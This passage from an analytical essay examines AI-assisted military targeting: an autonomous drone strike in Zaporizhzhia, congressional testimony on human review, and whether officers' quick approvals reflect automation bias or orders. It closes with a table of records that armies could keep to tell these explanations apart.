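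In the other attack, in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. This evidence is better than a manufacturer's word because it comes from a physical examination, but the article does not name the examiners.

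A drone that hits a building on the way to its target has failed at flying, as an ordinary missile can, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook people for propane tanks. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or aborted the attack. The case is therefore evidence of the risk of attacking with nobody watching, but it is weak evidence about how well AI recognises targets.

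The attack also shows how much depends on the instructions given before launch. The operators selected a category of object and left the drone to find one. The limit that the ICRC proposed to the UN expert group would have ruled out this attack, however well the drone flew, because a propane tank at a gas station is not military by nature.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone operates without a link behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. This is true of many missions but not inevitable. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned something from the wreckage, and a designer could add a recorder that survives the explosion or sends a last image when the link returns. Such a record would not help the victims, but it would help an inquiry establish whether the error lay with the software or the operators.

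### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that people may be unable to verify targets as fast as software produces them, though such testimony does not measure whether people can keep up.

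The strike rate in Iran gives only a rough idea of the pace of review, and it cannot show how long anyone spent on the school in Minab. A thousand targets in 24 hours would give a single reviewer 86 seconds for each, but many officers can review targets at once, and they can review fixed sites weeks before a war begins. The time spent on the school would be clear from the interval between Maven's recommendation and the final approval, together with the number of people who opened the file in between.

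The pace of strikes matters most for targets found during the fighting. Forces that strike all their prepared targets in the first days must find new ones, which cannot have had weeks of review. To keep striking at the opening rate, a commander must then add reviewers, shorten the reviews or accept less evidence.

### An officer's bias or an army's orders

Suppose an officer approves 298 of 300 recommendations in a day. The officer may trust the software too much. Or they may doubt many of the recommendations but approve them anyway, because a superior wants 300 targets by evening, because the rules require no further check, or because they were reprimanded for their last rejection. Training against automation bias might help an officer who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one who already suspects that the software is often wrong.

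The accounts from Gaza suggest that orders explain the officers' brief checks better than automation bias does. The officers said the army had decided that they did not need to examine the reasons behind each name, so an officer who took 20 seconds was following the procedure. One source in the Lavender investigation also described constant pressure from shouting superiors to produce more targets. On days without enough highly rated suspects, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Shereshevsky's experiment with Israeli personnel, which found no evidence of automation bias, fits this reading.

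Officers also have a motive to describe their superiors' orders, since doing so shifts the blame upwards. Claims about Minab call for similar caution, because people inside a review who say that staff trusted Maven too much blame the users and spare those who cut the civilian-harm team or set the timetable. Their claim may still be correct, but after a disaster any approval looks like too much trust, even one that would have seemed reasonable the day before.

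Individual bias is a more plausible explanation for the false report about the Chinese ship, which began with one analyst's mistake. But according to Schuler, different parts of the military and intelligence community use different systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying AI output. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". That may have made it harder to insist on an extra check, though nobody has shown that it influenced the analyst.

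An order can also have automation bias built into it. If Israeli commanders dropped the checks because a sample of several hundred names came out 90% correct, they decided for every officer below them how far to trust the software. The sample could not justify that trust once the army started attacking people with lower ratings, because the share of mistakes among them was probably higher. In that case the commanders have the bias, and testing the officers at the screen would not reveal it.

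### Records that could separate them

Armies could investigate this with records that targeting software can easily keep. No single record is conclusive, but bias and pressure should produce different patterns in the records.

| Record | What it would show if officers trust the software too much | What it would show if approval is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections by source | Fewer rejections of software's targets than of equally good targets from human analysts | Few rejections of either |
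| Rejections over time | A gradual decline as officers get used to the software | A sudden fall throughout the unit after a new order |
| Review times | Short reviews even when little is waiting | Reviews that shorten as the queue or the quota grows |
| Evidence opened | Available video or raw intelligence that officers leave unopened | Evidence that officers cannot reach, or that the procedure omits |
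| What follows a rejection | The rejection stands | A superior overrules it, or the target goes to another officer |
| Written orders | Required checks that officers skip | Waived checks, daily targets or time limits |

Review times are informative only alongside the workload. An officer on an eight-hour shift might receive 50 recommendations on a quiet day and 500 on a busy one. If the officer spends 9.6 minutes on each recommendation on the quiet day and 58 seconds on the busy day, reviewing fills both shifts, and the volume explains the haste. If the officer spends 20 seconds on each regardless, the quiet day's reviews take only 17 minutes, so something other than volume explains the speed, perhaps trust in the software or a procedure that requires nothing more. The written orders would help to distinguish between these explanations.

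A change in the software's settings provides another test of whether officers are catching its mistakes. Suppose 10% of its recommendations are wrong, and officers catch half of those while approving every valid target. They will reject 5% of all recommendations. The army then lowers the threshold for recommending a target to get more targets, and the share of wrong recommendations rises to 20%. Officers who are still checking as well as before should now reject 10%. If the rejection rate stays at 5%, they are catching only a quarter of the mistakes. If it was near zero both before and after the change, the review probably always caught few mistakes. To run this test, the army must record the threshold in force on each day and investigate enough strikes to know how many recommendations were wrong.

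Some patterns would remain ambiguous. A sudden fall in rejections could follow an order or a software update that removed many errors. An officer may leave the video unopened out of trust in the software, or because a superior is tracking how long reviews take. Interviews could help, preferably with officers who have left the unit and no longer depend on the commander for promotion. Inspectors could also give officers the same recommendations again, mixed with known mistakes and without a quota. If the officers then catch many more of the mistakes, pressure was the main problem. If they still approve nearly everything despite having the time and evidence, trust in the software is the better explanation.

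Investigators would need different records for each disputed case. For Minab, they would need the date of the database entry, the note about the school, and a list of who opened the file and for how long. For the Chinese ship, they would need the analyst's exchanges with the chatbot, each draft of the report, and the message that led someone to check it. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut attack is right, no officer approved individual targets, so the relevant records date from before the launch. They include the boundaries of the area, the reasons for believing that no civilians were there, and the results of any tests on people who were not soldiers.
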